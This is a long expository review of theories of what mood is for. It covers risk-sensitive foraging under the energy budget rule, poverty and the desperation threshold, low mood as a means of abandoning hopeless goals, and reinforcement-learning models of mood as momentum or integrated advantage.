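The juncos behaved as the energy budget rule predicts, but many other animals have not. Kacelnik and Bateson reviewed 59 studies of how animals respond to variability in food or water, including 19 in which researchers varied both the amount on offer and the animals' energy budgets. Fourteen of the 19 found some shift towards gambling when budgets were lower, but only eight found a complete switch from avoiding variability to preferring it. Kacelnik and Bateson suspected that the true success rate was even lower, since negative results are harder to publish. By 2013, according to Houston and Rosenström, a review had found the predicted switch in only 10 of 35 studies.

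Some early successes also had a design flaw. To control the birds' overall intake, Caraco's group made the wait after each reward proportional to its size, so the variable option varied in delay as well as amount. This was a problem because animals nearly always prefer variable delays to fixed ones, whatever their energy budget. The experiment with warm and cold juncos was designed to avoid it by changing the temperature, which alters a bird's needs but not its meals.

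All eight complete switches involved small fish, small birds or shrews. Pigeons showed no consistent preference. Among experiments that kept them at 80 to 85% of their normal weight, two found that they avoided variability, three found no preference and three found that they sought it. But pigeons are large enough to live at such weights for long periods, so these birds may never have been in danger of starving. The rule also seems to extend to shared reserves. Bumblebees whose colony had plenty of stored sugar avoided flowers with variable nectar, but stopped doing so when researchers removed some of the sugar.

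The order of an animal's choices is harder to explain by its reserves. A bird that gambles because it is short of food is even shorter after losing, so under the rule it should gamble again. If it wins, it may have enough to play safe. Houston and Rosenström report that monkeys and people often do the reverse, staying with a variable option after a win and leaving it after a loss. Rats also tend to stay after a win. This looks more like learning which option yields more than responding to need, which suggests that recent outcomes affect choices partly as evidence about the surroundings.

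### Poverty and the desperation threshold

Research on poverty has the same puzzle. Among 17,000 Swedes, poorer people put a smaller share of their savings into risky assets such as stocks. Yet in American states with lotteries, adults in the poorest 1% of postal areas spend an average of $600 a year on tickets, compared with $150 in the richest 1%. Each dollar spent on tickets returns only about 70 cents on average.

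In *Explaining the paradoxical effects of poverty on risk taking*, De Courson, Frankenhuis and Nettle (2026) propose that both patterns come from a desperation threshold, the level of resources at which people can just meet their basic needs. Such needs are often all or nothing. In *The desperation threshold*, a doctoral thesis on the model, Du Buisson de Courson (2026) gives the example of a tenant whose landlord can evict them for paying only 90% of the rent. A tenant who can barely pay has a great deal to lose from a bad bet, while one who can't pay has little left to lose and could save their home by winning.

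In laboratory tests, people usually earn points and must reach a set minimum to receive a payment. In one, 115 Canadian students gathered apples from virtual trees that had the same average yield but differed in variability. They needed enough apples to "survive the week" and earn $2. The less likely the steadier tree was to yield enough, the more often they chose the variable one. Du Buisson de Courson lists nine papers of this kind, and all found some shift towards risk among people who were falling short, although in one only men showed it. These experiments show that people can follow the rule when a researcher gives them a clear threshold, but people seldom have such a clear threshold in real life.

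De Courson, Frankenhuis and Nettle looked for a threshold in ordinary life in *Poverty is associated with both risk avoidance and risk taking* (2025). They followed 232 French and 240 British adults through up to 12 monthly surveys. Each month, participants made seven hypothetical choices between a 50% chance of €800 and a guaranteed sum, which rose from €100 to €700. The researchers measured resources objectively, by comparing household income with unavoidable costs, and subjectively, by asking people how likely they were to become destitute or lose their home or job.

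People with few resources were more likely than others to be at either extreme:

| Survey responses | Refused every gamble | Accepted more than four gambles |
|---|---|---|
| All responses | 17.4% | 6% |
| Lowest 5% by objective resources | 34.7% | 8.4% |
| Lowest 5% by subjective resources | 23.7% | 12% |

Anyone who accepted more than four gambles had turned down a guaranteed sum larger than the gamble's average payout of €400. This was twice as common among people who felt poorest as in the whole sample. It was also more common among people with the lowest objective resources, but that increase was smaller and could have been due to chance.

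The model predicts that risk-taking falls as resources decline, then rises again at the very bottom, forming a V. Two straight lines meeting at a turning point showed this V for subjective resources, though only 3.9% of responses were below that point. For objective resources, risk-taking did not reliably rise at the bottom, and smooth curves fitted the data no better than a straight line. This is good evidence that poverty is associated with more varied attitudes to risk, but weaker evidence for a switch at a particular level of resources.

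The subjective measure is also a problem for any theory of mood. As Du Buisson de Courson notes, someone panicking for another reason might both describe their finances as worse and be more willing to gamble. An agitated mood could then produce the pattern without any fall in reserves. Taking big risks could also have made some people poor, though participants' attitudes to risk were only moderately stable from month to month.

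Sudden changes in people's resources help separate cause from effect. After an unexpected flood in Australia, homeowners who had lost a lot of property took more risks in a gambling task than neighbours whose houses were just above the waterline. In American and Japanese samples who depended on regular payments, people became more willing to gamble as payday approached. The payday gambles concerned lifetime income, even though the participants were short of money for only a few days. Du Buisson de Courson suggests that falling short puts people in a risk-taking frame of mind that they then apply to unrelated decisions. Such carry-over distinguishes a mood from a calculated response to need. However, a study of two groups of Americans on relatively low incomes found no difference in risk-taking before and after payday.

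Most of this research measures resources and choices without measuring the mood that is supposed to connect them. A desperate person could work out that a gamble is worth taking without any change of mood. The predictions are also hard to test, because losing money should make people more cautious if they stay above the threshold but bolder if they fall below it. Researchers who don't know where the threshold is can explain either result afterwards.

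### A full bird in a poor field

We can test this view against the view that mood estimates the surroundings by looking at animals with large reserves in poor surroundings, or small reserves in rich ones. Suppose a fat starling has just arrived in fields with few grubs, and a starving one in fields with many. If mood estimates the surroundings, the fat bird's mood should fall as it learns how poor its fields are, and the starving bird's should rise as it learns how rich its fields are. If mood reflects reserves, the fat bird should stay bold while its fat lasts, and the starving bird should be cautious or desperate until it has eaten enough to recover.

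Such cases are hard to find in nature because birds in poor fields soon become thin. An experimenter could create them by feeding a bird well in an enclosure where its own searches usually fail, or by moving a thin bird to one where its searches usually succeed. The junco experiment partly does this. The cold changed what the birds needed while the seeds stayed the same, so their switch is hard to explain as a change in how much food they expected to find.

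The two views also differ in what an animal has to learn. A starling may be able to sense its energy reserves through hunger, without keeping any record of past successes and failures. Its mood could then last for days simply because fat takes days to rebuild. People can't sense their savings or the loyalty of their friends this way, so a mood that tracked those would have to depend on evidence and could be wrong.

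However, reserves alone don't determine how much risk an individual should take, so a mood that reflected only reserves would sometimes lead to the wrong choice. The energy budget rule also includes the average rate of gain, which depends on the surroundings. A junco that needs 35 more seeds should play safe where ten visits bring 40 on average, but gamble where they bring only 30. In Nettle's model, an individual should start gambling when its state falls below R + c − μ, where μ is the average payoff. If μ falls from 3 to 2, this threshold rises from 4 to 5, and an individual at 4.5 should switch from caution to gambling although its own state hasn't changed.

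## The view that low mood makes us give up unattainable goals

A novelist with good health, savings and loyal friends can still develop a low mood because no publisher will take her book. She could do well at other things, so her mood is hard to explain by her own condition or her surroundings. On the goal-centred view, she is responding to repeated failure at one goal, and the low mood is useful because it makes her readier to give that goal up.

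### When giving up is worthwhile

Effort uses time and energy that an individual could spend on something else. Some goals are impossible to reach, and an individual often can't tell which ones when it starts. If it persists at an impossible goal, it wastes that time and energy. A state that lowers motivation as failures accumulate would therefore be useful, provided that it doesn't lower motivation so fast that the individual abandons goals it could have reached.

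Suppose the novelist starts out 80% confident that her book is publishable. If it is, each publisher has a 20% chance of accepting it, and if it isn't, none ever will. Each refusal then multiplies the odds that the book is publishable by 0.8, so her confidence should fall to 57% after five refusals, 30% after ten and 12% after fifteen. If acceptance is worth 20 to her and each submission costs 1, her expected net gain from trying again is

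20 × 0.2 × (chance that the book is publishable) − 1

This stays above zero until the twelfth refusal. But if she could instead spend the time on a magazine article with an expected net gain of 1, she should give up on the book after the seventh. Like a starling deciding when to leave a patch of grubs, she has to consider what else is available.

This calculation doesn't explain why she would need a mood to act on it. Wrosch and Miller (2009), in *Depressive Symptoms Can Be Useful*, suggest that goals are hard to abandon because people organise so much of their behaviour around reaching them. Low mood may have evolved to help people withdraw when they otherwise wouldn't.

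### Klinger's sequence and Nesse's theory

In 1975 the psychologist Eric Klinger described what happens when people can't reach something they are committed to. They first try harder, then become aggressive, then depressed, and eventually recover. In *Explaining depression*, Nesse credits Klinger with starting modern work on how mood regulates the pursuit of goals. In this account, rapid progress raises mood, which encourages more effort and more risk-taking. When efforts are failing, low mood makes people hold back, save their resources and reconsider their options. If no other approach looks promising, they lose the motivation to pursue the goal and can turn to something else.

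Some evidence suggests that mood follows progress towards goals. Nesse cites work by the psychologists Charles Carver and Michael Scheier in which mood depended mainly on how fast people were approaching a goal, not on how much they already had. Mood also fell more readily when people were blocked from something they wanted than when they could not escape a danger. Other researchers found that people became more distressed as they realised they would not reach a goal such as having children, and that their distress dropped abruptly once they gave it up. These findings fit the theory, but they would also make sense if wanting something unattainable were simply unpleasant and the unpleasantness served no purpose.

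One objection is that many depressed people don't let go, and may brood for months over a lost job or a former partner. Klinger and Nesse reply that ordinary low mood can escalate into depression when someone is unable to give up a goal. Nesse's examples of goals that trap people include pleasing everyone and reforming an alcoholic partner. Giving up such a goal can mean losing a social identity or what gives life meaning, and anxiety can stop people from taking the risks needed to leave a bad situation. People can also stop working towards a goal while remaining committed to it, which leaves them with neither the goal nor a replacement.

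This reply is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because supporters can say the mechanism worked when people with low mood give up and was blocked when they brood instead. A better test is to follow people over time and see whether low mood comes before giving up a goal.

The theory can also be true even if severe depression isn't useful. Nesse denies that natural selection shaped severe depression, which affects more than 10% of Americans, and asks why selection left people so vulnerable to it. One suggestion is that modern goals are larger and take longer than those for which the mechanism evolved. A forager can learn in an afternoon that a berry patch is empty, but someone training for a profession may need ten years to find out that they won't succeed.

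### Does low mood help people let go?

Wrosch and Miller followed 97 girls in Vancouver, aged 15 to 19 at the start, for about 19 months. None had had a psychiatric disorder, but nearly all were at high risk of depression because of their family history or habits of thought. The girls reported their depressive symptoms four times. The first three times, they also rated how easily they usually let go of important goals they had to stop pursuing, and how readily they took up new ones.

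Girls with more depressive symptoms at the start became better at letting go over the following year. On a scale from 4 to 20, scores for letting go rose by about 2 points among the quarter of girls with the most symptoms but hardly changed among the quarter with the fewest. Initial symptoms explained 21% of the variation between girls in how these scores changed. Symptoms then fell steeply among the girls who had become much better at letting go, as Klinger's sequence would suggest.

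The evidence for this later recovery is weaker than it first appears. Changes in how readily the girls let go of goals explained about 30% of the variation in how their symptoms changed, but the periods over which the two were measured partly overlapped. The girls who improved most at letting go had also started with more symptoms, so their symptoms had more room to fall. When Wrosch and Miller predicted only the symptoms at the final session, after allowing for all earlier symptoms, changes in letting go explained just 3% of the variation. The questionnaires also asked about general habits, so they don't show whether a girl gave up a particular goal or whether she was right to.

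Wrosch also co-wrote a later paper, *Well-Being as a Resource for Goal Reengagement* (Haase, Singer and colleagues, 2021), which did not find the main effect in young adults. The researchers followed 124 Canadian students for 13 months and 257 German graduates for eight, measuring negative feelings such as guilt and shame in the students and depressive symptoms in the graduates. Neither predicted a change in how easily people let go of goals, and the estimates were slightly in the opposite direction to the expected effect. Haase and colleagues suggest that depressive symptoms might have this effect more in adolescence than in adulthood, or only when the symptoms are strong enough. Both explanations are possible, but the results count against the idea that mild low mood generally makes people better at letting go.

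The two papers are more consistent about new goals. Depressive symptoms did not make the girls in Vancouver more ready to take up new goals. The students and graduates who were happier, were more satisfied with life or had a stronger sense of purpose became more ready to do so. These results suggest that low mood, at most, helps people give up goals. If it evolved to move effort from a hopeless goal to a better one, we might expect it to help them take up new goals too.

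### Why failure at one goal should affect the rest

A more basic problem for the view is that people with low mood do less of almost everything. Turner cites evidence that they work less, socialise less, look after their children less and wash less, whatever caused the low mood. If the novelist only needed to give up on her book, she would do better to lose interest in it and stay enthusiastic about cooking and seeing friends.

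An estimate about one goal should affect effort towards that goal, while an estimate of how favourable the environment is should affect effort in general. Nesse uses both ideas, and foraging bumblebees illustrate the difference. A bee that finds little nectar in one patch should try another. But as the evening air cools, foraging in any patch eventually uses more energy than it provides, so the bee should stop until conditions improve.

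Failure at one goal is evidence about other goals that depend on some of the same things. Suppose half of someone's projects succeed in normal times but only a tenth succeed in bad times, perhaps because the person is ill or has fallen out with useful allies. If they start out thinking there is a 20% chance that times are bad, they should give a new project a 42% chance of success. One failure should raise their estimate of the chance of bad times to 31% and lower their estimate of the next project's chance of success to 38%. After failures at three different projects, these figures should be 59% and 26%. Failing three times at the same project should affect their expectations for other projects less, because the problem may be specific to that project.

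By this reasoning, the novelist should become more pessimistic about other kinds of writing, which depend on the same skills, and only slightly more pessimistic about cooking. She might reasonably do less of everything if the years of failure had also used up her savings or made her ill, but then her depleted reserves would explain the change. She may also have reason to pause while she works out what to do next. This would temporarily reduce all her activity, as Klinger's account suggests, without implying that everything else was hopeless.

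Turner describes Nesse's model of when a general reduction in effort is useful. The model compares three ways of investing resources. One individual always invests the same amount, another always invests 10% of what it has, and a "moody" one invests less after failures and more after successes. The moody strategy does best if the environment is moderately predictable, so that failures tend to follow failures and successes tend to follow successes. This supports the view that mood estimates how favourable the environment is more than the view that low mood makes us give up particular goals, because the moody individual responds to failure by investing less in general.

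People can also keep acting on a lesson from failure after it no longer applies. *Larval Zebrafish as a Model for Mechanistic Discovery in Mental Health* describes an experiment on learned helplessness, in which people or animals stop trying to control unpleasant events after a period when nothing they did helped. One group could stop an unpleasant noise by pressing a button, while another group had a button that did nothing. In a later test, people whose button had done nothing did not try to stop the noise, although people in the other groups did. Their pessimism was reasonable given their experience, but it kept them from finding out that they could now stop the noise.

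### How a zebrafish gives up

The clearest evidence of a mechanism for giving up comes from larval zebrafish. They normally swim against a current to hold their position, using what they see to judge whether they are moving. Chen, Duque and colleagues (2025), in *Norepinephrine changes behavioral state through astroglial purinergic signaling*, held fish in gel with their tails free and projected moving stripes beneath them. Sometimes the stripes moved in response to the fish's tail movements, as if the fish were swimming forwards. At other times the tail movements had no effect, so the fish seemed to be making no progress. They then swam more vigorously for a while before giving up for tens of seconds.

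In 2019, Mu and colleagues found that glia, which are brain cells other than neurons, accumulate evidence that swimming is futile and then suppress it. Chen and colleagues later worked out how. When swimming fails, certain neurons release norepinephrine, a chemical that excites the swimming circuits and activates the glia. The glia release ATP, which enzymes outside the cells convert into adenosine. Adenosine then stimulates neurons that suppress swimming. Because this pathway is slower than the direct effect of norepinephrine, the fish swims harder before it stops.

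Drugs can affect the two phases separately. A drug that prevented norepinephrine from activating the glia made the fish less likely to give up but did not affect their initial burst of effort. Another drug, which blocked a different norepinephrine receptor, greatly weakened the burst. Caffeine, which blocks adenosine receptors, reduced giving up without affecting how often the fish struggled. The fish's behaviour resembles Klinger's sequence, in which people try harder before they lose motivation.

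Glial activity resembles an estimate in some ways. It rises as failures accumulate, it leads the fish to stop, and it could be wrong if the fish were moving but couldn't see that it was. But the effect lasts for tens of seconds, which is much too short for a mood. The experiment also tested only swimming, so it is unclear whether such an estimate would concern one goal or the world in general.

The threshold for giving up can also change for longer periods. In *Ketamine induces plasticity in a norepinephrine-astroglial circuit to promote behavioral perseverance*, Duque, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that a brief dose of ketamine, an anaesthetic that also acts as a fast antidepressant, made fish less likely to give up long afterwards. *Discouraged zebrafish help reveal how ketamine works in the brain*, an account from Janelia, the research institute where some of the team worked, reports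 that the effect lasted more than a day. Long exposure to stress hormones made fish give up more readily. A lasting change in how much failure an animal will tolerate is closer to a mood, although drugs and hormones caused these changes, and a natural run of failures might not.

Giving up early may be useful. To screen antidepressants, researchers put mice or rats in water they can't escape from and time how long they swim before they start to float. They usually interpret floating as helplessness, and antidepressants make the animals swim for longer. Nesse points out that the floating animals don't drown, and argues that those on antidepressants would drown sooner in a natural environment. Turner also cites evidence that floating is the best strategy because it saves energy. If so, the drugs make these animals persist for longer than is good for them.

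### Other possible functions of low mood

Some theorists think low mood evolved mainly for social reasons. According to social risk theory, low mood occurs when people are in danger of becoming more of a burden than a help to their group. It makes them sensitive to rejection, submissive and reluctant to compete, so the group is less likely to exclude them. This would explain why humiliation and job loss often lead to depression. Hagen instead sees depression as a way of bargaining for help at critical times, such as after the birth of a child.

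Others hold that depression focuses people's attention on solving difficult problems, especially social ones. On this view, brooding over a failed marriage could be useful rather than a failure to let go. The disease theory holds that low mood helps people avoid catching or spreading infections, and makes them rest when they are ill. Depression often occurs with inflammation, and some anti-inflammatory drugs may relieve it, though Turner considers the evidence for this thin.

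Functions like these are easy to invent, and each has some evidence in its favour. Turner thinks the debate has stalled partly because supporters of different theories try to explain different things. Some begin with brain activity, others with illness or with what clinicians observe. Turner proposes two tests based on how researchers study fear and disgust. A theory should explain what reliably triggers low mood in everyday life and how low mood reliably changes behaviour. It should also show how those changes helped our ancestors survive and reproduce.

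Disgust passes both tests as a defence against infection. Rotten food and open wounds trigger it, people respond by spitting or vomiting, and those who are more easily disgusted get fewer infections. Applying the same tests to low mood, Turner argues that the social risk theory can't explain why people become low after failing at a private project, such as a painting they never meant to show anyone. The disease theory doesn't easily explain why depressed people wash less, since people trying to avoid infection should wash more. Disgust also already protects people from infection, so a second system might have added little.

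Turner concludes that low mood evolved to limit the use of resources when people are less likely than usual to make worthwhile gains. This explains why so many kinds of failure, loss and illness cause low mood, and why it reduces so many kinds of activity. The second test is harder to pass, and for this Turner relies on the success of the moody strategy in Nesse's model and on the energy that mice save by floating. Turner responds to Nettle's objection about restless, risk-taking animals by arguing that severe hunger overrides their low mood and makes them active.

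The case against the rival theories is weaker than Turner suggests. In the disease theory, low mood also makes ill people rest, and someone resting to recover might well wash less. The test of causes and effects also favours very general theories, which can pass it without making many risky predictions, because almost any setback could make worthwhile gains less likely and almost any activity uses resources.

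Keller and Nesse tested a more specific prediction: if the symptoms of low mood help with different problems, different setbacks should produce different symptoms. Two preliminary studies found such differences. In a larger study, people whose low mood followed a bereavement or the end of a romance tended to report sadness, loss of pleasure, poor appetite and guilt. Chronic stress and failure more often led to tiredness and sleeping too much. We would expect tiredness after failure if low mood makes people stop wasting effort, though failure and chronic stress could also just be exhausting.

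Turner accepts that symptoms vary with their causes but doubts that low mood has several separate functions. To show that it does, researchers would need to find people who could become low after one kind of setback but not another. They would also need to show that each kind of low mood changes behaviour in ways that help with its own cause and can't be explained by a single general function. Turner finds little evidence of either. If low mood has a single function and reduces effort towards all goals, it is better described as a general estimate of favourability that responds strongly to failed goals than as a mechanism for giving up any one of them.

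The most direct test of this view would be to study people who can't experience low mood. Doctors learned how useful pain is in the same way, by studying people born without it, most of whom die by early adulthood. Nesse notes that people without low mood would be hard to tell apart from those who are merely fortunate. The nearest equivalents are people with hypomania, a state of unusually high mood and energy, who make impulsive decisions and start too many projects. When Nesse was writing, researchers had not yet confirmed whether people with hypomania also persist too long at hopeless projects.

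## The view that mood tracks whether things are getting better or worse

The momentum view of Eldar and colleagues resembles Carver and Scheier's finding about progress towards goals, but it applies to rewards in general. On this view, mood depends on how rewards are changing rather than how large they are. A starling whose poor fields have begun to improve should be in a better mood than one whose rich fields are getting worse, even if the second bird is eating more.

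In this theory, mood and learning affect each other. Rewards that are better than expected raise mood, and rewards that are worse than expected lower it. Mood then changes how later rewards feel, so the same grub seems better to a bird in a good mood. Since the bird learns from how rewards feel, its mood also changes what it comes to expect. As evidence that surprises affect mood, Eldar and colleagues cite experiments in which people's happiness followed surprises more than total winnings. To support the claim that mood changes how rewards feel, they cite evidence that rewards influence depressed people's choices less, apparently because the rewards are worth less to them rather than because they learn more slowly.

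### How mood could speed up learning

Suppose a starling feeds in a row of cherry trees and expects 10 cherries from each. An ordinary learner keeps a separate estimate for each tree and revises it only after visiting that tree. In Eldar and colleagues' model, the starling also keeps a running average of its recent prediction errors across all the trees. This average is its mood:

new m = m + η′ × [(r − v) − m]

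The starling's mood also affects how it revises its estimate for the tree it has just visited:

new v = v + η × (f × m + r − v)

Here r is the reward the starling got from the tree, and v is the reward it expected, so r − v is the prediction error. The starling arrives at the tree with mood m, which is zero when neutral. The learning rates are η for the estimates and η′ for mood. The scaling factor f sets how strongly mood affects the perceived reward. If f is 0, the second equation becomes the ordinary learning rule.

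Suppose that rain has raised the yield of every tree to 15. Let η be 0.2, η′ be 0.5 and f be 1, and let the starling start in a neutral mood. The first tree produces a prediction error of 5, so the estimate for that tree rises by 0.2 × 5 = 1.0, and mood rises to 2.5. The second tree's 15 cherries then feel like 17.5, so the estimate for that tree rises by 0.2 × 7.5 = 1.5, whereas an ordinary learner's would rise by 1.0. The estimate for the third tree rises by 1.75. Over many more trees, the rise per tree approaches 2.0, twice the ordinary amount.

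A perfect learner would realise that the rain had affected every tree and raise all its estimates at once. But an animal may not know how many such influences there are or which trees each one affects, since trees in one valley may share weather that trees in the next do not. A single running average is simpler, and it works if the places an animal visits in succession tend to change together. Eldar and colleagues think such links are common, because gains in skills, resources, status and mates often go together.

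The same average helps an animal keep up with a trend, even at a single tree. If a tree yields one more cherry at each visit, an ordinary learner with a learning rate of 0.2 ends up expecting 5 too few, because its correction (0.2 × 5) then equals the rise. With mood, the gap and the mood both settle at 2.5, so the correction, 0.2 × (2.5 + 2.5), again equals the rise. Eldar and colleagues also derive this mechanism from probability theory. When rewards have a momentum that drifts over time, the best way to infer the momentum is to keep a running average of recent prediction errors.

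In autumn the trend reverses and fruit becomes rare, so each piece may still be a pleasant surprise. Low mood makes the fruit feel less rewarding, so expectations fall quickly enough for the animal to change its behaviour, for example by hibernating.

When rewards have no common cause and follow no trend, mood only adds errors. If only the first tree had improved and the second still yielded 10, the starling's good mood would raise its estimate for the second tree to 10.5. A run of luck would mislead the starling in the same way.

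The model explains why moods spread from one activity to another more easily than the threshold theories do, because it includes only one mood, which affects every reward. But it doesn't cover threats, and Eldar and colleagues leave open whether an anxious mood could represent momentum in harmful outcomes.

### A rich but steady world

Suppose the starling now keeps returning to one tree, which used to yield 10 cherries and now always yields 15. With the same settings as before, its estimate and mood change as follows:

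| Visits | Estimate without mood | Estimate with mood | Mood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.0 | 11.0 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 12.4 | 13.5 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 13.4 | 15.0 | 1.4 |
| 7 | 14.0 | 15.3 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 14.3 | 15.3 | −0.2 |
| 15 | 14.8 | 15.0 | 0.0 |

Mood helps at first, because the estimate reaches 15 within five visits. It then pushes the estimate slightly too high, so the starling is mildly disappointed a few times. By the fifteenth visit the starling's mood is neutral again. The tree still yields 50% more than it used to, but this no longer surprises the bird.

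If mood estimates how rich the surroundings are, as in Nettle and Bateson's account, a bird in rich fields should stay ready to act on faint signs of food for as long as the fields stay rich. In the momentum model, by contrast, the bird's expectations reflect how rich the fields are, while its mood reflects only how far recent rewards have been above or below those expectations. Mood should therefore be neutral in any steady environment, rich or poor. If one starling's food falls from 20 grubs a day to 10 while another's rises from 5 to 10, the two birds will have the same amount of food but, for a while, opposite moods.

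The disagreement is partly about which quantity to call mood. A bird with high expectations and a neutral mood would still fly down readily in its usual fields, as Nettle and Bateson predict. The two views make more clearly different predictions about unfamiliar rewards, for which the bird has no expectations. If mood estimates the level of reward, a bird from steadily rich fields should be more optimistic about a new kind of food than a bird from steadily poor ones. If mood tracks only change, both birds should be equally optimistic about it.

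The momentum view has more difficulty explaining lasting low mood in people whose circumstances have been bad for years, since their expectations have had time to adjust. Eldar and colleagues suggest that some people learn less from disappointments than from pleasant surprises. Suppose a tree yields either 0 or 20 cherries with equal probability, and a learner raises its estimate by 30% of each positive prediction error but lowers it by only 10% of each negative one. The learner's estimate will settle around 15, while the true average is 10. Its prediction error will then average −5, so its mood will stay low even though the yield isn't getting worse.

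Eldar and colleagues connect this idea to depression through serotonin, a chemical messenger in the brain. Low serotonin function is associated with depression, risk-taking and poor learning from negative outcomes. But this explanation implies that depressed people expect too much, whereas low mood usually makes people pessimistic. It might fit someone who keeps gambling and being disappointed better than someone who has stopped trying.

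### Mood that keeps itself going

The starling's overshoot in the table was small and soon died out. In Eldar and Niv (2015), in *Interaction between emotional state and learning underlies mood instability*, an earlier version of the model has a stronger feedback loop. Mood affects how a reward feels, and the felt reward, instead of the actual one, then determines the next change in mood. The felt reward is

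felt reward = r × f^m

where m can range from −1 in the worst mood to 1 in the best. In this version, f multiplies the reward, so mood has no effect on it when f is 1. When f is above 1, rewards feel larger in a good mood and smaller in a bad one. When f is below 1 the effect reverses, as it might for someone who finds a small coin just after winning the lottery and hardly notices it.

Eldar and Niv simulated a learner that received 500 rewards in a row, each worth 10. When f was 1, its expectation rose to 10 and its mood became stable. When f was 1.2, its expectation and mood kept rising and falling.

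The cycle begins with a pleasant surprise, which improves the learner's mood. In the best possible mood, a reward of 10 feels like 12, so the learner comes to expect more than 10. As its expectation catches up with the felt reward, the surprises get smaller and its mood falls back towards neutral. The reward then feels like 10 again, which is less than the learner expects. The disappointment lowers its mood, which makes the next reward feel smaller still, down to 8.3 in the worst possible mood. Eventually the learner expects so little that a reward of 10 is a pleasant surprise, and the cycle starts again.

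The loop needs a first surprise to set it off, so a learner that starts out expecting a reward of exactly 10 never begins to cycle. Since the rewards never change, someone with this pattern might seem to have good and bad spells for no reason. Eldar and Niv found that cycles appeared whenever there was some initial prediction error and the effect of mood was strong enough, given the size of the reward and the two learning rates. They got similar results with random rewards, with several sources of reward, and when mood added to the felt reward instead of multiplying it.

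In the model, therefore, learning calms mood by making rewards predictable, but mood also changes how rewards feel, which amplifies surprises. Mood should be unstable in people whose moods strongly affect how rewards feel, or whose expectations adjust slowly compared with their moods.

### The wheel of fortune

Eldar and Niv tested whether a large, unexpected win or loss changes how people value later rewards. They analysed data from 56 people, 30 of whom did the experiment at a computer and 26 in a brain scanner. Participants played three games, each with its own three slot machines, which paid out 25 cents with probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. They had 42 turns in each game to learn which machine was best, and they rated how they felt three times during each game.

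Between the first and second games, participants watched a wheel of fortune spin for 42 seconds. The researchers had fixed the wheel so that half the participants won $7 and half lost $7. In a test after the third game, participants chose between machines from different games without seeing the results. In 18 of these choices, the two machines had the same chance of paying out. Someone who preferred a machine from the second game to an equally good one from the first had presumably valued its rewards more highly.

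Average mood rose by 0.38 among the winners and fell by 0.97 among the losers, on a scale from −5 to 5. By the third game, the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant. All participants also completed the Hypomanic Personality Scale, a questionnaire whose higher scores are associated with less stable moods and a greater risk of bipolar disorder.

Among people with high scores, winners preferred machines they had learned about after the wheel, and losers preferred machines they had learned about before it. People with low scores showed no such bias. When asked how often each machine paid out, high scorers were not biased either, so the wheel seems to have changed how much they valued a win rather than how often they thought they had won.

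The brain scans supported this interpretation. Responses to rewards in the striatum, a region deep in the brain, reflect prediction errors. People with higher questionnaire scores had stronger striatal responses to the 25-cent rewards after a win on the wheel and weaker ones after a loss. Eldar and Niv also estimated f for each person from their choices, and it tended to be higher in people with less stable moods, although the correlation was modest (0.30).

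The preference for particular machines appeared in both the computer and scanner groups, which makes it more convincing, but it only just reached statistical significance in each. The results also don't prove that mood caused the bias. As Eldar and Niv acknowledge, an unexpected win could independently improve mood and make later rewards feel better. They also say that a full test of the loop would need several mood-changing events in a row, whereas this experiment had only one.

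Mood had no apparent effect on felt rewards in people with stable moods, which is a problem for the claim that this effect evolved to help animals learn. Winning or losing on the wheel changed their mood too, but a model without the effect explained their behaviour just as well as the full model. If the effect were a normal and useful function of mood, we would expect to find it in them as well.

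One possible reply is that mood could not have helped people learn in this experiment. The wheel had no connection with the slot machines, so a good learner should have ignored it. In people with stable moods, mood may affect how good a reward seems only when the rewards are related, or the effect may be too weak to detect with a $7 prize. A better test would make the machines improve or deteriorate together, then check whether people whose moods affect how good rewards seem learn about the change faster. Without such evidence, the experiment supports the theory's account of unstable moods better than its account of what mood is for.

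### Is bipolar disorder a runaway loop?

If the loop can make mood swing without any lasting change in circumstances, it might help to explain bipolar disorder, in which people have episodes of abnormally high and low mood. Moningka and Mason (2024), in *Misperceiving Momentum*, tested this by scanning 21 people with the disorder and 21 without it while they played for uncertain rewards. Moningka and Mason found that momentum excessively biased striatal prediction errors in the people with bipolar disorder, and identified weaker communication between the striatum and the insula, another brain region, as a possible source of this bias.

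*Neural signatures of risk-taking adaptions across health, bipolar disorder, and lithium treatment*, a study in which people made choices and rated their mood at home, casts some doubt on the other half of the loop, the effect of outcomes on mood. It reports that patients with bipolar disorder had the most unstable moods. Wins made participants happier and losses made them less happy, but these effects were not reliably stronger in people with more signs of the disorder. The loop could still be stronger in patients if their moods have an unusually large effect on how rewards feel, as Moningka and Mason's results suggest.

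Other researchers think people with bipolar disorder may learn unusually fast from rewards and punishments. Ivanova (2025) describes recent proposals of this kind, in which patients form stronger expectations even between episodes. Faster learning does not fit easily with the momentum model, because it should help expectations catch up with rewards and so calm mood, unless mood also changes faster or has a greater effect on felt rewards.

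Brief laboratory tasks also can't capture a full mood cycle, which usually takes months outside the laboratory. *Mood as a vehicle of reinforcement learning* (Eldar, 2025) describes a long-term study that used a mobile platform and wearable sensors of brain activity to predict people's mood up to five days ahead. This suggests that researchers can study mood over more realistic periods. But any slowly changing mood is somewhat predictable, so a successful forecast would not by itself show that the loop caused the changes in mood.

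### Mood as a measure of how well one is choosing

Bennett, Davidson and Niv (2022), in *A Model of Mood as Integrated Advantage*, revise the theory by asking what the surprises are about. In their Integrated Advantage model, mood depends on whether an individual has been choosing better or worse than it usually does. The advantage of an action is

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where s is the situation, a is the chosen action, Q(s, a) is the reward that the individual can expect from that action, and V(s) is the reward it can expect in that situation given how it usually behaves. Mood is a running total of these advantages in which older ones gradually fade.

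Suppose the starling visits a tree with 10 cherries three times out of four and a tree with 20 the rest of the time. The value of the situation is 12.5, so choosing the better tree has an advantage of 7.5 and choosing the worse one, −2.5. A good mood means that the bird's recent choices have been better than its habits, so it should move its habits further in the same direction. Once it always visits the better tree, the value of the situation rises to 20 and the advantage of choosing that tree falls to zero. Like the original momentum model, this one predicts a neutral mood in a rich but steady world.

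In Eldar and colleagues' model, mood helps expectations catch up faster with a changing environment, whereas in Bennett and colleagues' model it helps an individual improve its behaviour faster. Bennett and colleagues compare this to a technique in mathematical optimisation, also called momentum, in which each adjustment continues partly in the direction of earlier ones. This makes a few unlucky results less likely to push the learner in the wrong direction.

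If an individual sees only the result of its own choice, it can use the prediction error to estimate the advantage, and the models make similar predictions. Their predictions differ when the individual also learns what the alternatives would have produced. Someone who wins $10 when they expected $5 has a positive prediction error. If they then learn that their other option would have paid $50, their choice had a negative advantage, so according to the advantage model their mood should fall even though they still have the $10.

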